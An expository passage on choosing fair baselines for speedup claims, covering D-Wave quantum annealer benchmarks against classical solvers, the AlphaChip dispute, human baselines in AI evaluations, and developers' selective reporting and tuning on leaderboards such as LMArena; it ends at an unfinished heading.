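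That argument holds for the logistics firm's own problems, and on general problems McGeoch found the device merely competitive. The large ratio came from comparing a general-purpose program with a special-purpose machine on the problems the machine was built to solve. The local search that beat the machine on those problems can be described in three sentences, so it didn't take months of tuning. Tuning the classical side is fair whenever the claim is about what quantum hardware adds. If the claim is about a purchase, the buyer should count the programmer's wages and compare them with the price of the machine, which Aaronson put at around $10 million.

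Both sides had an interest in the outcome. D-Wave's founder, Geordie Rose, had retained McGeoch as an outside consultant, and she spent a month at the company. By January 2017 she worked for D-Wave directly, as Aaronson noted in *Insert D-Wave Post Here*. Dash and Puget worked for IBM, whose product had done badly in the comparison. Dash could still test the claim fairly because Rose, McGeoch and Wang gave him the exact test problems and told him that the paper had described them wrongly. Without those files, he would have kept testing the wrong problems, as he did in the first version of his note.

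### The 2025 claim about approximate answers

After 2013, simulated annealing became the usual comparison, but it also had weaknesses. In *Google, D-Wave, and the case of the factor-10^8 speedup for WHAT?*, Aaronson relayed Selby's doubts about using it as the standard on the grounds that everything else needs fine-tuning. The D-Wave machine that beat simulated annealing in *Demonstration of a scaling advantage for a quantum annealer over simulated annealing* scaled significantly worse than the annealing form of quantum Monte Carlo (QMC).

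Munoz Bauza and Lidar (2024), in *Scaling Advantage in Approximate Optimization with Quantum Annealing*, compared quantum annealing against a much stronger competing method. They looked for good answers instead of perfect ones, measuring the time needed to come within a fraction ε of the lowest possible cost with 99% probability. To reduce errors on a D-Wave Advantage, they stored each variable in three qubits, tied these to a fourth, and took a majority vote. This left up to 1,322 variables for the problems themselves. They generated 125 random problems at each size.

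The classical method was parallel tempering with isoenergetic cluster moves (PT-ICM). It runs many copies of a problem at different temperatures and swaps the temperatures between copies, so that a copy stuck at a low temperature can get unstuck at a higher one. It also swaps clusters of variables between copies in a way that leaves their total energy, the quantity being minimized, unchanged. Munoz Bauza and Lidar tried four sets of temperatures and used whichever did best.

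The researchers fitted each method's time to cNᵅ, where N is the number of variables, so a smaller α means better scaling. For answers within 1% of the optimum, α was 1.69 ± 0.12 for the annealer and 1.93 ± 0.03 for PT-ICM. That difference multiplies the annealer's lead by about 1.7 as problems grow from 142 to 1,322 variables. For answers within 1.25%, the exponents were 1.15 ± 0.22 and 1.87 ± 0.02, though the annealer's fit used only the three largest sizes. For more accurate answers, PT-ICM scaled better than the annealer. The researchers called PT-ICM the best general classical heuristic available. The university's press office titled its announcement *Quantum computer outperforms supercomputers in approximate optimization tasks* (2025), but the classical program was general-purpose code for ordinary processors.

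In *Toward quantum scaling advantage in approximate optimization* (2025), Pawłowski, Tarasiuk and colleagues tested a different classical method, a "simulated bifurcation machine", on the same problems, which Munoz Bauza and Lidar had published. The method ran on a graphics processor and represents each variable as a simulated particle that starts near zero. The program slowly changes a setting until zero becomes unstable and each particle moves to the positive or negative side, pushed by its neighbours. The sign of the particle's final position gives that variable's value. With all overheads counted, the method scaled as well as the annealer or better for accuracies up to about 1%. With four graphics processors, or counting only the time spent computing, it did so at every accuracy tested.

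Versions of simulated bifurcation had existed for several years by 2025, so the claim that the annealer had beaten the best available algorithm was wrong. It had shown what Rønnow and colleagues call a potential speedup over one named algorithm. Pawłowski and colleagues found that the annealer scaled better than their method on some three-dimensional problems when they counted only the annealing time, but not when they added programming and readout.

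Affiliations need checking here too, and one paper's title page is not enough. The 2024 paper lists both its authors at the University of Southern California and acknowledges funding from American defence agencies. A 2026 American Physical Society meeting listing for a talk on the same work gives D-Wave as Munoz Bauza's employer. Three of the reply's five authors list Quantumz.io, a company in Warsaw. Pawłowski also listed it on Hanussek, Pawłowski and colleagues (2026), *Quantum-inspired dynamical models on quantum and classical annealers*, in which VeloxQ, a classical solver, ran faster than D-Wave's newest machine. These ties don't make either result wrong, and the shared problems let third parties check both. The reply was under review for more than a year before a journal published it in July 2026.

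Bernal Neira's October 2026 survey, *Quantum-Classical Hybrid Methods for Optimization*, found studies in which a quantum component helped under particular conditions, but none that established a general advantage for a complete system over strong classical alternatives.

### AlphaChip

AI research also has a long dispute about simulated annealing. In 2021 Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues at Google published *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* in *Nature*. Their system, later named AlphaChip, places the large blocks of a computer chip one at a time, learning by trial and error from a score based on wire length and crowding. The paper reported that in under six hours the system produced layouts as good as or better than those of human engineers, who could take months. Its main comparison was with Google's own engineers and RePlAce, an academic placement program.

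Critics inside and outside Google thought a well-tuned annealer would have been a harder test. For *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the parts missing from Google's public code and found that simulated annealing generally did better than Google's method. Google responded with *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), by Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean. They objected that the San Diego team had skipped pre-training, in which the system practises on other chips first, and had used a twentieth as many experience-gathering processes and half as many graphics processors. They also said the team had stopped training too early and tested on outdated chip designs.

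Pre-training is part of the method, so testing without it means testing a weaker system. Google's complaint about this is fair, much as Dash's was about CPLEX. But the critics had some excuse for leaving it out, since Google had written in the notes to its public code that training from scratch had matched the published results on one test chip. Outsiders also could not repeat the original comparison, because it used Google's own chip designs.

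*Nature* attached an editor's note to the paper in 2023 while it looked into the objections, then removed the note in 2024 and published an addendum. Google says it has used AlphaChip in several generations of its AI processors. That is good evidence that the layouts are usable, but it doesn't show whether annealing would have produced equally good ones with fewer resources. Here too the critics had interests to declare. Igor Markov, one of the most persistent, worked for Synopsys, which sells chip-design software. At the end of 2024 the two sides still had no test that both accepted. A convincing test would use modern chip designs that anyone can download, a pre-trained AlphaChip, and an annealer set up by people who believe in annealing, and it would give each method the same amount of computation.

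Weak rival methods were also common in machine learning research on solving the equations of fluid flow. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning for fluid-related partial differential equations*, examined 76 papers that claimed to beat standard numerical methods and found that 60 of them (79%) had used a weak one for comparison. Their rules for a fair comparison were to match either accuracy or running time, and to use an efficient numerical method for the problem. The review covers research up to 2024 and doesn't measure how well current systems do, but it gives readers a reason to look up the rival method before reading the speedup.

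### People as the baseline

The term "human-level" doesn't specify which humans. Rein and colleagues (2023) gave the questions in *GPQA*, a test of graduate-level science, to two groups. People with or pursuing doctorates in the relevant field scored 65%. Equally able people from other fields scored 34%, with web access and more than half an hour per question. A model that scored 50% would have done better than the second group but worse than the first.

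In *Recommendations and Reporting Checklist for Rigorous & Transparent Human Baselines in Model Evaluations*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines and found shortcomings throughout. They recommend that evaluators state which population their participants represent, give people and models the same questions and instructions, and report how they recruited, trained and paid participants. Pay matters because participants paid a flat fee for a dull task have little reason to check their answers.

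Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) took more care than most over the human baseline in *TasteVal*, which tests how well AI models design experiments and interpret the results on eight AI research tasks. They recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and paid each of them to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. A separate AI model wrote and ran all the code for both people and models, so that only the choice of experiments differed. Every participant had 40 hours of computing on one graphics processor and 120 hours of elapsed time. The expert baseline needed 2.3 times as much computing time as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The model's final scores were about 14% higher.

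The expert baseline is the best human attempt on each task, while the model's figure is an average over six runs. This favours the humans, so the model's lead is more impressive than it first looks. The humans' advantage grows with the number of people who try each task. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of two people averages 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, the best of three 0.85 and the best of ten 1.54. *TasteVal* had 24 experts for eight tasks, or about three per task. Ten per task would have produced a noticeably higher baseline. The published interval does not account for this, because the calculation redraws the tasks and the model's runs but keeps the same expert results for each task. Jaffe and Sherburn say that the ratio depends on their experts' skill.

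Other conditions pull in different directions:

- **AI help.** The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. That is the right rule for comparing a model with a person. A laboratory deciding whether to leave its researchers out of the loop needs a different baseline, a researcher who has the model to work with, and *TasteVal* did not test one.
- **Cost.** An expert attempt cost $9,123 on average, including wages of $119 an hour, and an Opus 5.5 run cost $282. At equal cost the model could have had 32 attempts, so equal computing time understates its advantage for anyone paying the bill.
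- **Familiarity.** A checking program sent back 5.6 of the experts' proposals per run, mostly for being too vague, against 0.5 of the model's. The experts' rejection rate fell by 69% between their first ten hours of computing and their last ten. They were still learning how to use the set-up, although rejections did not use up any of their computing time.
- **Time limit.** A short limit can favour whichever side starts faster. Here it made little difference: cutting every run off at any point from 10 hours onwards left the model's ratio between 2.0 and 2.4.

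Jaffe and Sherburn also tried four of the tasks without telling the models how their work would be scored, as often happens in real research. The score of an older model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the expert baseline to 0.54. This doesn't show that experts are twice as good when the goal is unclear, because the experts knew how they would be scored and never attempted the harder version. The 0.54 is therefore a lower bound on how the model compares with people. With only four tasks, the fall could also be chance.

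*TasteVal* supports the claim that the best current model designs experiments more efficiently than the best of two or three unaided experts, on tasks with quick and clear scoring. This is a strong result, but it does not support the claim that the model is "better than any AI researcher", which nobody could test with 24 people.

### A procedure for choosing

1. Decide whose question the comparison answers. For "does quantum hardware help?" or "is this a scientific advance?", the rival is the best method known to anyone. For "should we buy it?", the rival is whatever the buyer would otherwise use, including a person with last year's tools.
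2. Match the output. If the system gives answers without proof, compare it with methods that do the same. If it gives approximate answers, set the same accuracy for both sides.
3. Include a simple method that a competent programmer could write in a day. If it comes close to the vendor's system, the test problems are too easy or the system adds little.
4. Search for specialised methods in neighbouring fields, under other names. Simulated bifurcation came from physics, and the linear form of the CPLEX problem from a textbook technique in operations research.
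5. Ask someone who wants the rival to win to set it up. Record how many hours of tuning each side received, and who employs the people doing it.
6. For a human baseline, state the population, the number of people per task, their pay, preparation and tools, and whether the score is an average or the best. Report both if possible.
7. Get the test problems, or ask for them publicly. A vendor who releases them is accepting a risk, and deserves some credit for it before anyone has run a single rival.
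8. Search again before repeating an old result. A journalist who still called PT-ICM the best classical method in the summer of 2026 would have missed a published reply.

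## Test problems built to suit the quantum annealer

The D-Wave Two showed no speedup on random problems in the January 2014 test, but those problems may have been poorly suited to revealing one. Katzgraber, Hamze and Andrist (2014) argued in *Glassy Chimeras could be blind to quantum speedup* that random problems drawn on the chip's Chimera wiring are unusually easy. In a three-dimensional spin glass, cooling below a critical temperature traps the variables in one of many energy valleys separated by high barriers. On Chimera, this freezing happens only at absolute zero. Simulated annealing (SA) never gets that cold, so it can keep moving between valleys. The quantum annealer's supposed strength is tunnelling through high barriers, and these problems have few of them.

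If that is right, the device failed in 2014 partly because of the test. Researchers therefore began to design harder problems, which gave them a lot of influence over the outcome.

### Planting the answer

Hen and colleagues chose the answer first and then built a problem around it. Suppose the chosen answer sets every variable to +1. In a closed loop of four linked variables, three links get a weight of −1, which favors agreement, and the fourth gets a weight of +1, which favors disagreement. The chosen answer then has an energy of −3 + 1 = −2, where lower is better. No setting can have a lower energy, because satisfying all four links would require exactly one change of sign around the loop, and a loop has to end on the value it started with.

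The designer then lays many such loops over the chip and adds up the weights on any link that loops share. The total energy is the sum of the loops' energies, and the planted answer minimizes each of them, so it is also a best answer to the whole problem. To plant a less obvious answer, the designer reverses the sign of the weight on each link whose two variables differ in that answer.

Planting a known solution removes the need for an exact solver to confirm the best answer. It also lets the designer adjust the difficulty, which peaks at an intermediate ratio of loops to variables. Hen and colleagues found no evidence of a speedup on their hardest problems and could not rule one out on some of the easier ones.

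D-Wave objected within days. King (2015), in *Performance of a quantum annealer on range-limited constraint satisfaction problems*, pointed out that the largest weight grew with the size of the problem, since more loops could share one link. The chip accepts only a limited range of weights, so it has to shrink them all to fit, which makes its control errors matter more. The complaint was reasonable, because the test handicapped the hardware for reasons unrelated to quantum annealing. King generated similar problems with a cap on the weights, and D-Wave used the same kind of cap in its own 2017 problems.

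### Google's weak and strong clusters

Denchev and colleagues went further and designed a problem around tunnelling. They used the D-Wave 2X, a later machine with 1,152 qubits, and treated each eight-qubit cell of the chip as a cluster, with strong links favouring the same value for all its qubits. The clusters come in pairs. Every qubit in the "strong" cluster has a single-variable weight of size 1 pulling it down, and every qubit in the "weak" cluster has a weight of 0.44 pulling it up. Four links between the clusters favour matching values.

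In the best answer, both clusters point down. Pointing the weak cluster down loses 8 × 0.44 = 3.52 from its own weights but gains 4 from the links. Early in an anneal, however, the neighbours are still disordered and exert no steady pull, so each weak qubit's own weight makes it point up. By the time the links dominate, the weak cluster has already settled pointing up.

SA changes one variable at a time. With the strong cluster already pointing down, the cheapest route for turning the weak one over looks like this:

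| Qubits flipped | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in cost | 0 | +6.9 | +11.8 | +14.6 | +15.5 | +14.4 | +11.3 | +6.2 | −1.0 |

The program has to climb 15.5 in energy to reach a state that is only 1 lower than where it started. At a temperature of 1, it accepts the four uphill flips in a row about once in 5.5 million tries. At a temperature of 5, it accepts them about 4% of the time, but a difference of 1 then matters so little that the cluster points the wrong way almost as often as the right way. The largest test problems had 945 qubits, or about 59 pairs of clusters, and the program had to get every pair right.

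A quantum annealer can flip all eight qubits together. The barrier is tall but only eight flips wide, no matter how many pairs the problem contains. For a single pair, Google's physical model of the chip predicted success in 85% of runs, and the device succeeded in about 90%.

The team made larger problems by linking neighbouring strong clusters at random, with some links favouring agreement and others disagreement. It made 100 problems of each size. On a typical 945-variable problem, simulated annealing (SA) needed about a billion runs to find the best answer once. At Google's rate of five billion attempted flips a second, those runs would take about 110 days on one processor core, or 500 days for a 99% chance of success. The D-Wave 2X needed a fraction of a second of annealing. Google reported that SA took 1.8 × 10⁸ times as long as the D-Wave 2X at the largest size. Tuning and running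 the classical programs used millions of processor cores for several days.

### Three comparisons in one paper

The factor of 10⁸ over simulated annealing became the headline, but the same paper also compared the machine with two other classical methods and got quite different results.

Against SA, the D-Wave 2X had both a huge lead and better scaling, so the lead grew with the size of the problem.

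The annealer was far faster than quantum Monte Carlo (QMC), but its running time scaled about the same way. QMC's time grows with the width of the barrier at the same rate, but QMC is slow because it has to update many copies of every variable. The annealer was up to 10⁸ times faster in places. After the team retuned QMC using what it knew about the clusters, the annealer was about 10⁶ times faster on the median problem and up to 10⁸ times faster on the harder ones. A constant factor of a million would be worth having if the problem were useful, and Denchev and colleagues argued that constant factors matter because better hardware can raise them. They had predicted from tests on an older chip that the annealer would be only 10⁴ times faster than SA at about 1,000 variables. The newer chip, which had less noise and a colder refrigerator, exceeded that prediction.

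The D-Wave 2X had no lead over Alex Selby's solver. The solver merges each column of four qubits within a cell into one larger variable. It then picks a tree-like set of these variables that covers about 77% of the qubits and finds the best setting for the whole set in one step. It can therefore flip a whole weak cluster without passing through the high-energy states that form the barrier. Denchev and colleagues therefore wrote that "one cannot claim a quantum speedup", though they expected such methods to stop working on future chips with denser connections between qubits.

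Mandrà, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Strengths and weaknesses of weak-strong cluster problems*, tested a wider range of classical methods on Google's problems. Some were "sequential", meaning that they change one control steadily from start to finish, as simulated annealing and the quantum annealer do. Population annealing, for example, cools many copies at once and keeps replacing poor copies with better ones. Other methods were generic but not sequential, and the rest exploited the structure of the chip or the problem. The simplest of these, the "super-spin" method, replaces each eight-qubit cluster with a single variable, so a 224-qubit problem shrinks to 28 variables and becomes trivial to solve.

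| Classical method | What it exploits | Result against the D-Wave 2X |
|---|---|---|
| SA, population annealing | nothing | scales worse |
| QMC | nothing | scales about the same; up to 10⁸ times slower |
| Parallel tempering with cluster moves (PT-ICM) | nothing specific to these problems | scales better |
| Selby's solver | the chip's wiring | scales better; similar running time |
| Super-spin | Google's clusters | scales best; similar running time |

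Mandrà and colleagues thought it somewhat unfair to use a program that exploits how the problem was built. The PT-ICM row therefore matters most, because it shows that a general-purpose method also scaled better than the quantum annealer.

They also doubted that the advantage over simulated annealing would last. The random links between strong clusters create additional barriers, which can be too wide for tunnelling to help. The share of problems with several well-separated energy valleys rose with size, and these problems were already the majority at 945 qubits. They loosely extrapolated that the annealer's scaling might worsen on a chip with about 2,000 qubits. Google had designed the small parts of the problem to suit the annealer, but the effect of those parts could fade as the problems grew.

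### D-Wave's 2,500-fold claim

D-Wave's next machine, the 2000Q, had about 2,000 qubits. On 17 January 2017 the company posted a preprint, *Quantum Annealing amid Local Ruggedness and Global Frustration*, claiming that the machine was 2,500 times faster than the best classical competition, a figure Aaronson quoted at the time. The revised version gives a maximum speedup of 2,600 times, counting annealing time only.

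In the study, D-Wave responded to several earlier criticisms. It included Selby's solver and ran SA, QMC and the rotating-magnet model on graphics processors, which made them roughly 1,000 times faster than on a single core. D-Wave also conceded that Google's problems had little to do with practical work, because their difficulty lay mostly inside the clusters.

The new problems, called "frustrated cluster loops", combined clusters with planted answers. D-Wave made each eight-qubit cell act as a single logical variable and laid frustrated loops over the resulting square grid, which was at most 16 × 16. It then weakened the links between cells, so that flipping a cell meant crossing a high barrier for a small gain. Raising the barriers slowed SA badly and QMC less. It made no difference to Selby's solver, which handles a cell in one step, but the annealer was still about 1,000 times faster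 than that solver at the largest size.

In a press release of 24 January 2017, *Latest generation system, available this quarter for shipment, solves larger problems faster*, D-Wave described the test problems as "both challenging and relevant to real-world applications" and gave the lead as "1000 to 10000 times". Aaronson thought the sceptics now had to match the performance on classical computers. If nobody had done that after a year or so, he wrote, it would be time to take the speedup seriously.

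The reply, *The pitfalls of planar spin-glass benchmarks*, came on 2 March, just over six weeks after the claim. In it, Salvatore Mandrà, Helmut Katzgraber and Creighton Thomas showed that a classical algorithm from the 1960s solves the grid problems exactly, in time that grows only polynomially with their size. D-Wave had given them its test problems and raw data.

### How matching solves the problem

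Treating each cell as one variable turns D-Wave's problem into a flat grid with weights on the links and none on the variables. A link is "broken" if the values of its two variables conflict with the sign of its weight. The aim is to minimize the total magnitude of the weights on broken links.

Each small square of the grid has four variables at its corners and four links as its sides. In some squares the signs of the weights conflict, as in the planted loop above, so every setting of the variables breaks one or three links. Physicists call these squares frustrated. In all other squares, every setting breaks zero, two or four links.

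Neighbouring squares share a side, so a broken side of a frustrated square also belongs to the square next to it. If that second square is frustrated too, the trail of broken sides can stop there. Otherwise the square needs another broken side, and the trail continues into a third square. The trails end up joining frustrated squares in pairs or running off the edge of the grid. Finding the best setting means pairing up the frustrated squares so that the broken sides have the least total weight, a task mathematicians call minimum-weight perfect matching.

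Suppose a grid has four frustrated squares, A, B, C and D, far from the edge, and every link has a weight of size 1. B is one step to the right of A, C is two steps above A, and D is three steps to the right of A.

| Pairing | Links broken |
|---|---|
| A with B, C with D | 1 + 5 = 6 |
| A with D, B with C | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| A with C, B with D | 2 + 2 = 4 |

Joining the two closest squares first gives the wrong answer. With 20 frustrated squares there are 654,729,075 possible pairings, but Jack Edmonds's matching algorithm finds the best one without listing them all.

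Matching requires that the network be planar, meaning it can be drawn on paper with no links crossing, and that the variables have no weights of their own. D-Wave's grid met both requirements. Mandrà, Katzgraber and Thomas wrote that Google's 2015 problems had the same flaw, but their case against those problems is weaker. Every qubit in Google's clusters has a single-variable weight, so matching as they describe it does not apply directly, and they tested it only on D-Wave's design.

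The time matching took on one core of an ordinary processor grew as a power of the number of variables, while the times of the 2000Q and PT-ICM grew exponentially. The 2000Q was very fast on the small problems that fit on it. The three physicists extrapolated its times and estimated that matching would be about 1,000 times faster than the 2000Q on problems with twice as many logical variables as the chip could hold.

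### Was it fair to use matching?

D-Wave responded to this objection in its revised paper. It acknowledges in the summary that the logical problems "can be solved in polynomial time", but argues that they are still hard for general heuristics that use no information about how the problems were designed. The annealer does not use that information either, so on this view a fair comparison is with other methods that do not use it.

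That argument defends a narrow claim, that the 2000Q beat four particular programs at finding answers in a landscape of tall, thin barriers. It does not support the press release's claim of relevance to real applications. Customers with a flat grid problem would use matching, and those with other problems would want evidence from problems that matching cannot solve. The summary on D-Wave's web page for the study gives the lead as three to four orders of magnitude and leaves out the point about polynomial time.

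D-Wave's own team had an exact method that worked well on these problems. For a second test, in which each solver had to find every separate group of best answers, the team generated 50,000 problems and kept the 74 whose best answers formed several well-separated groups. To choose them, it solved the problems by dynamic programming, which builds up the best answer piece by piece and typically took less than a second per problem. In the test, the annealer found every group in about 30 milliseconds of annealing, while Selby's solver, the fastest classical solver tested, took about 30 seconds. If the test had included dynamic programming, the annealer's lead would typically have been about thirtyfold or less instead of a thousandfold.

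Katzgraber thought the 2000Q's performance was real. He told Aaronson that small changes to the problems could rule out matching algorithms while leaving the machine's lead largely intact. But he saw no evidence that such a lead would grow with problem size or come from quantum computation. He thought special-purpose hardware running its native problem was enough to explain it.

### Two later designs

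*The pitfalls of planar spin-glass benchmarks* had suggested moving to networks with unavoidable crossings. By the end of 2017, Katzgraber's prediction had largely come true. In *A deceptive step towards quantum speedup detection*, Mandrà and Katzgraber (2017) modified D-Wave's design into "deceptive cluster loops", on which the 2000Q beat every leading classical heuristic they knew of. The lead was sizeable but roughly constant, with no noticeable improvement in scaling. This is probably the machine's best result from that period, partly because two of its sharpest critics produced it. D-Wave's web page *A Deceptive Step Towards Quantum Speedup Detection* repeats the paper's sentence about outperforming all the heuristics but omits the next one, about scaling.

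Tameem Albash and Daniel Lidar looked for better scaling and found it, but only over simulated annealing (SA). In *Demonstration of a scaling advantage for a quantum annealer over simulated annealing*, they planted answers on a square grid of cells, much as D-Wave had done, and added small "gadgets" to some of the cells. The gadgets gave the problems a measurable best annealing time, which earlier tests had lacked. They also made matching unreliable. Many settings of the grid tie for best, and the gadgets favour only those in which certain cells point up. Matching finds one of the tied settings, but often not one the gadgets favour.

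The problems therefore avoided the 2017 objection. On sizes up to about 2,000 qubits, the 2000Q scaled better than simulated annealing but worse than quantum Monte Carlo. This is a potential speedup over simulated annealing only, whereas the deceptive loops gave a constant-factor lead over many algorithms.

### From a mechanism to a useful advantage

One clear case can show that a mechanism exists, so the designer of a test problem is right to choose the case where the effect should be largest. Google's cluster problems are good evidence that tunnelling across eight qubits helps the D-Wave 2X find answers that simulated annealing misses. They cannot show that the machine is better in general, because Google did not draw them from the problems people need to solve.

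To get from the first claim to the second, someone has to find the mechanism at work in problems that nobody built for it. Denchev and colleagues tried this with number partitioning, in which the task is to split a list of N numbers into two groups with sums as nearly equal as possible. The problem has applications in scheduling and chip design, and its landscape is extremely rugged. No annealer could represent the hard cases, so the team simulated quantum annealing on ordinary computers. It fitted the running time of each method to 2^(αN), where a smaller α means better scaling, and listed published results for specialised algorithms alongside:

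| Method | α |
|---|---|
| SA | 0.98 |
| Branch and bound with a number-partitioning heuristic | 0.87 |
| QMC | 0.81 |
| Quantum annealing, simulated in three ways | 0.80 to 0.82 |
| Best specialised classical algorithm listed | 0.291 |

Tunnelling also helped on a problem that Google had not invented. Leaving constant factors aside, quantum Monte Carlo (QMC) would be about 360 times faster than simulated annealing at N = 50. But the specialised algorithm would be about 65 million times faster than QMC, so tunnelling gave no practical advantage on this problem.

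### Questions about a designed problem

1. Who designed the problems, and did they aim at a particular rival? D-Wave set the density of its cluster loops at the point where SA found the underlying grids hardest. McGeoch, King and colleagues (2017), in *Optimization with Clause Problems*, another D-Wave report, openly call their problems "contrived" to trouble SA and Selby's solver. That is a good way to study a rival's weaknesses but a poor way to rank it.
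2. How many candidates did the designers reject, and on what grounds? Keeping 74 problems out of 50,000 is defensible if the rule concerns the problems themselves and the designers publish it. Choosing them after seeing which system won would make the result worthless.
3. How large is the problem once someone merges the variables that always move together? D-Wave's 2,000-qubit problems had at most 256 logical variables.
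4. Does the structure put the problem in a class with a known fast solution? The person to ask is a specialist in algorithms with no stake in the machine. If the designers can produce the best answer cheaply themselves, they should explain why their method is not among the competitors.
5. Does the lead survive small changes? Useful ones include adding links that cross, giving the variables weights of their own, and loosening the clusters. The rivals should run again on each new version, since a change that defeats one shortcut may open another.
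6. Does the favourable feature last as the problems grow? Google's thin barriers mattered less as the random links between clusters multiplied.
7. Can the vendor name a customer's problem with the same feature? If so, the next test should use that problem, including whatever the machine loses in fitting it onto the chip.

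## Benchmarks that AI developers choose, see or tune for

Physicists had to invent problems that suited D-Wave's annealer, but AI developers seldom need to invent benchmarks because many already exist. Developers decide which ones to run, which scores to publish and what to train on beforehand. A published score can overstate a model's ability because the developer left out bad results, trained the model towards the test's format or grader, or let the answers into the training data, or because the test itself is faulty. Each of these problems leaves different traces, so a reader has to check for them separately.

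### Publishing only the wins

Suppose two models are equally good, and the gap between their scores on any one benchmark is due to chance, with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points. If the developer of one model tests both on 20 benchmarks, its model will score higher on about ten of them, by an average of 2 points. If the developer's launch table contains only those ten, every row will be accurate, but the model will appear to be consistently better than its rival.

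Choosing among versions of a model has a similar effect. Imagine a leaderboard of 20 equally good models, each with a true score of 1200 and a measured score that varies by chance with a standard deviation of 10. Even if every developer tests one version, the highest of the 20 scores will average 1219. Now let one developer test several versions in private, all equally good, and publish only the best score:

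| Versions it tests | Average score it publishes | Chance that it comes first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1200 | 5% |
| 3 | 1208 | 14% |
| 10 | 1215 | 34% |
| 27 | 1220 | 59% |

The top score hardly changes, averaging 1222 in the last row. The main change is in which developer gets it. If all 20 developers tested ten versions each, the top score would average 1227.

### Chatbot Arena and Llama 4 Maverick

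Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores. A model that leads another by 50 points wins about 57% of the votes between them.

When Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025, it reported a score of 1417 on the ranking site LMArena for an "experimental chat version", which was not the version it released for download (announcement quoted on Simon Willison's blog, 2025). LMArena's operators said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customised for human preference (also quoted by Willison). They then added the released version, which ranked 32nd on 12 April, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). A Meta spokesperson replied that the company experiments with "all types of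 custom variants" (quoted in The Verge Today's *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*).

Meta had disclosed the difference only with the word "experimental", which few readers would have understood to mean that they could not get the model with that score. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page places the released model a respectable 15th of 101 models at its release on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number. The Decoder noted that the gaps between models on the Arena leaderboard were often small, so 32nd place sounds worse than it was.

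Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that the leaderboard site had let some developers privately test many versions of their models without requiring them to publish every score. The paper used records of two million votes on 243 models from 42 developers. Before the release of Llama 4, Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard and 16 on the leaderboard for images. Google had ten on the main leaderboard, and academic laboratories had none.

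To measure the benefit, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance alone can easily produce a 17-point gap. A developer who could publish either score would choose the higher one. The researchers also submitted two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

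Their estimates of the gain from more versions are less solid. The paper's text says that testing 20 versions raises the best score by about 50 points in simulation, while a summary box says that ten versions raise it by about 100. The first figure implies that versions' scores have a standard deviation of about 27 points, and the second implies about 65. Two versions drawn at random typically differ by slightly more than one standard deviation, so the 38-point gap between the larger models fits the lower estimate better, although one pair of models can't settle the question.

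Many of the researchers who wrote the paper worked at Cohere, which builds models that compete on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this. Their complaint began with Cohere's experience submitting a model. But anyone with two copies of a model and access to the site could repeat the central experiment.

LMArena promised in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* to state openly that every developer may test several versions of a model. If a developer had tested more than ten at once, LMArena would mark the model's score "provisional" until it had received 2,000 new votes after release. It argued that the bias from picking the best-scoring version "vanishes rapidly" as new votes arrive. According to The Decoder, LMArena also disputed that submitting several versions automatically gives an advantage.

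They are right that new votes reduce the effect of luck. After 2,000 votes against closely matched opponents, chance moves a score by about 8 points, so picking the best of ten equally good versions adds about 12. If the site pools old and new votes, that gain falls to 6 points with 2,000 new votes and to about 2 with 8,000. New votes do not help when a developer has picked the version that Arena's voters really do prefer, because that version keeps its lead on the site whether or not it is better at anything else. The scores of the other 26 versions also remain unpublished. Willison was disappointed that the operators' first reply did not address this. He thought that leaving scores unpublished gave developers a reason to game the leaderboard and hid useful evidence about how well they build models.

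Singh and colleagues recommended that the site publish every score permanently and limit each developer to a disclosed number of private versions, such as three at a time. Until a leaderboard does that, readers can ask the developer how many versions it tested and check whether its new launch table omits any benchmarks from the previous one.

### Training towards the grader

Testing on Arena also gives developers training data, because a developer that runs its model on its own servers can keep the prompts. Singh and colleagues found that the share of prompts Cohere could collect rose from 5.9% when it had one version on the site to 19.4% when it had three. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had together received 30%.

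To measure how much such data helps, they trained versions of a model on equal amounts of material, varying the share that came from Arena. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of difficult prompts like those Arena's visitors write. The win rate was 23.5% with no Arena data and 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the mixture. Performance on other tasks improved little, so a developer could double a model's score on this test without making it much more useful elsewhere. The size of the effect may differ for the largest models, which start from a much higher level.

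The usual defence against this kind of inflation is a held-out set, questions that the test's owner keeps secret and uses only for scoring. If a model does much better on the public questions than on the secret ones, it has probably learned the public ones. But a held-out set drawn from Arena would not have caught the problem here, because the training had made the model better at Arena's kind of prompt in general, including new prompts. To detect tuning to a format, an evaluator needs a second test of the same skill with a different format and a different grader.

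Human graders can also reward the wrong thing. Surge AI, which has an interest in the matter because it sells human evaluations of AI models, reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one example, the winning answer to a question about *The Wizard of Oz* included something made up. Surge AI also described the customised Maverick answering "what time is it?" with bullet points, bold text and emojis instead of a direct reply. Some disagreement is a matter of taste, and the votes Surge AI chose may not have been typical. Still, random voting would produce about the same rate of disagreement. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) lists the broader risk that models can overfit to the formats and subjects that are popular on a voting site.

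### Answers in the training data

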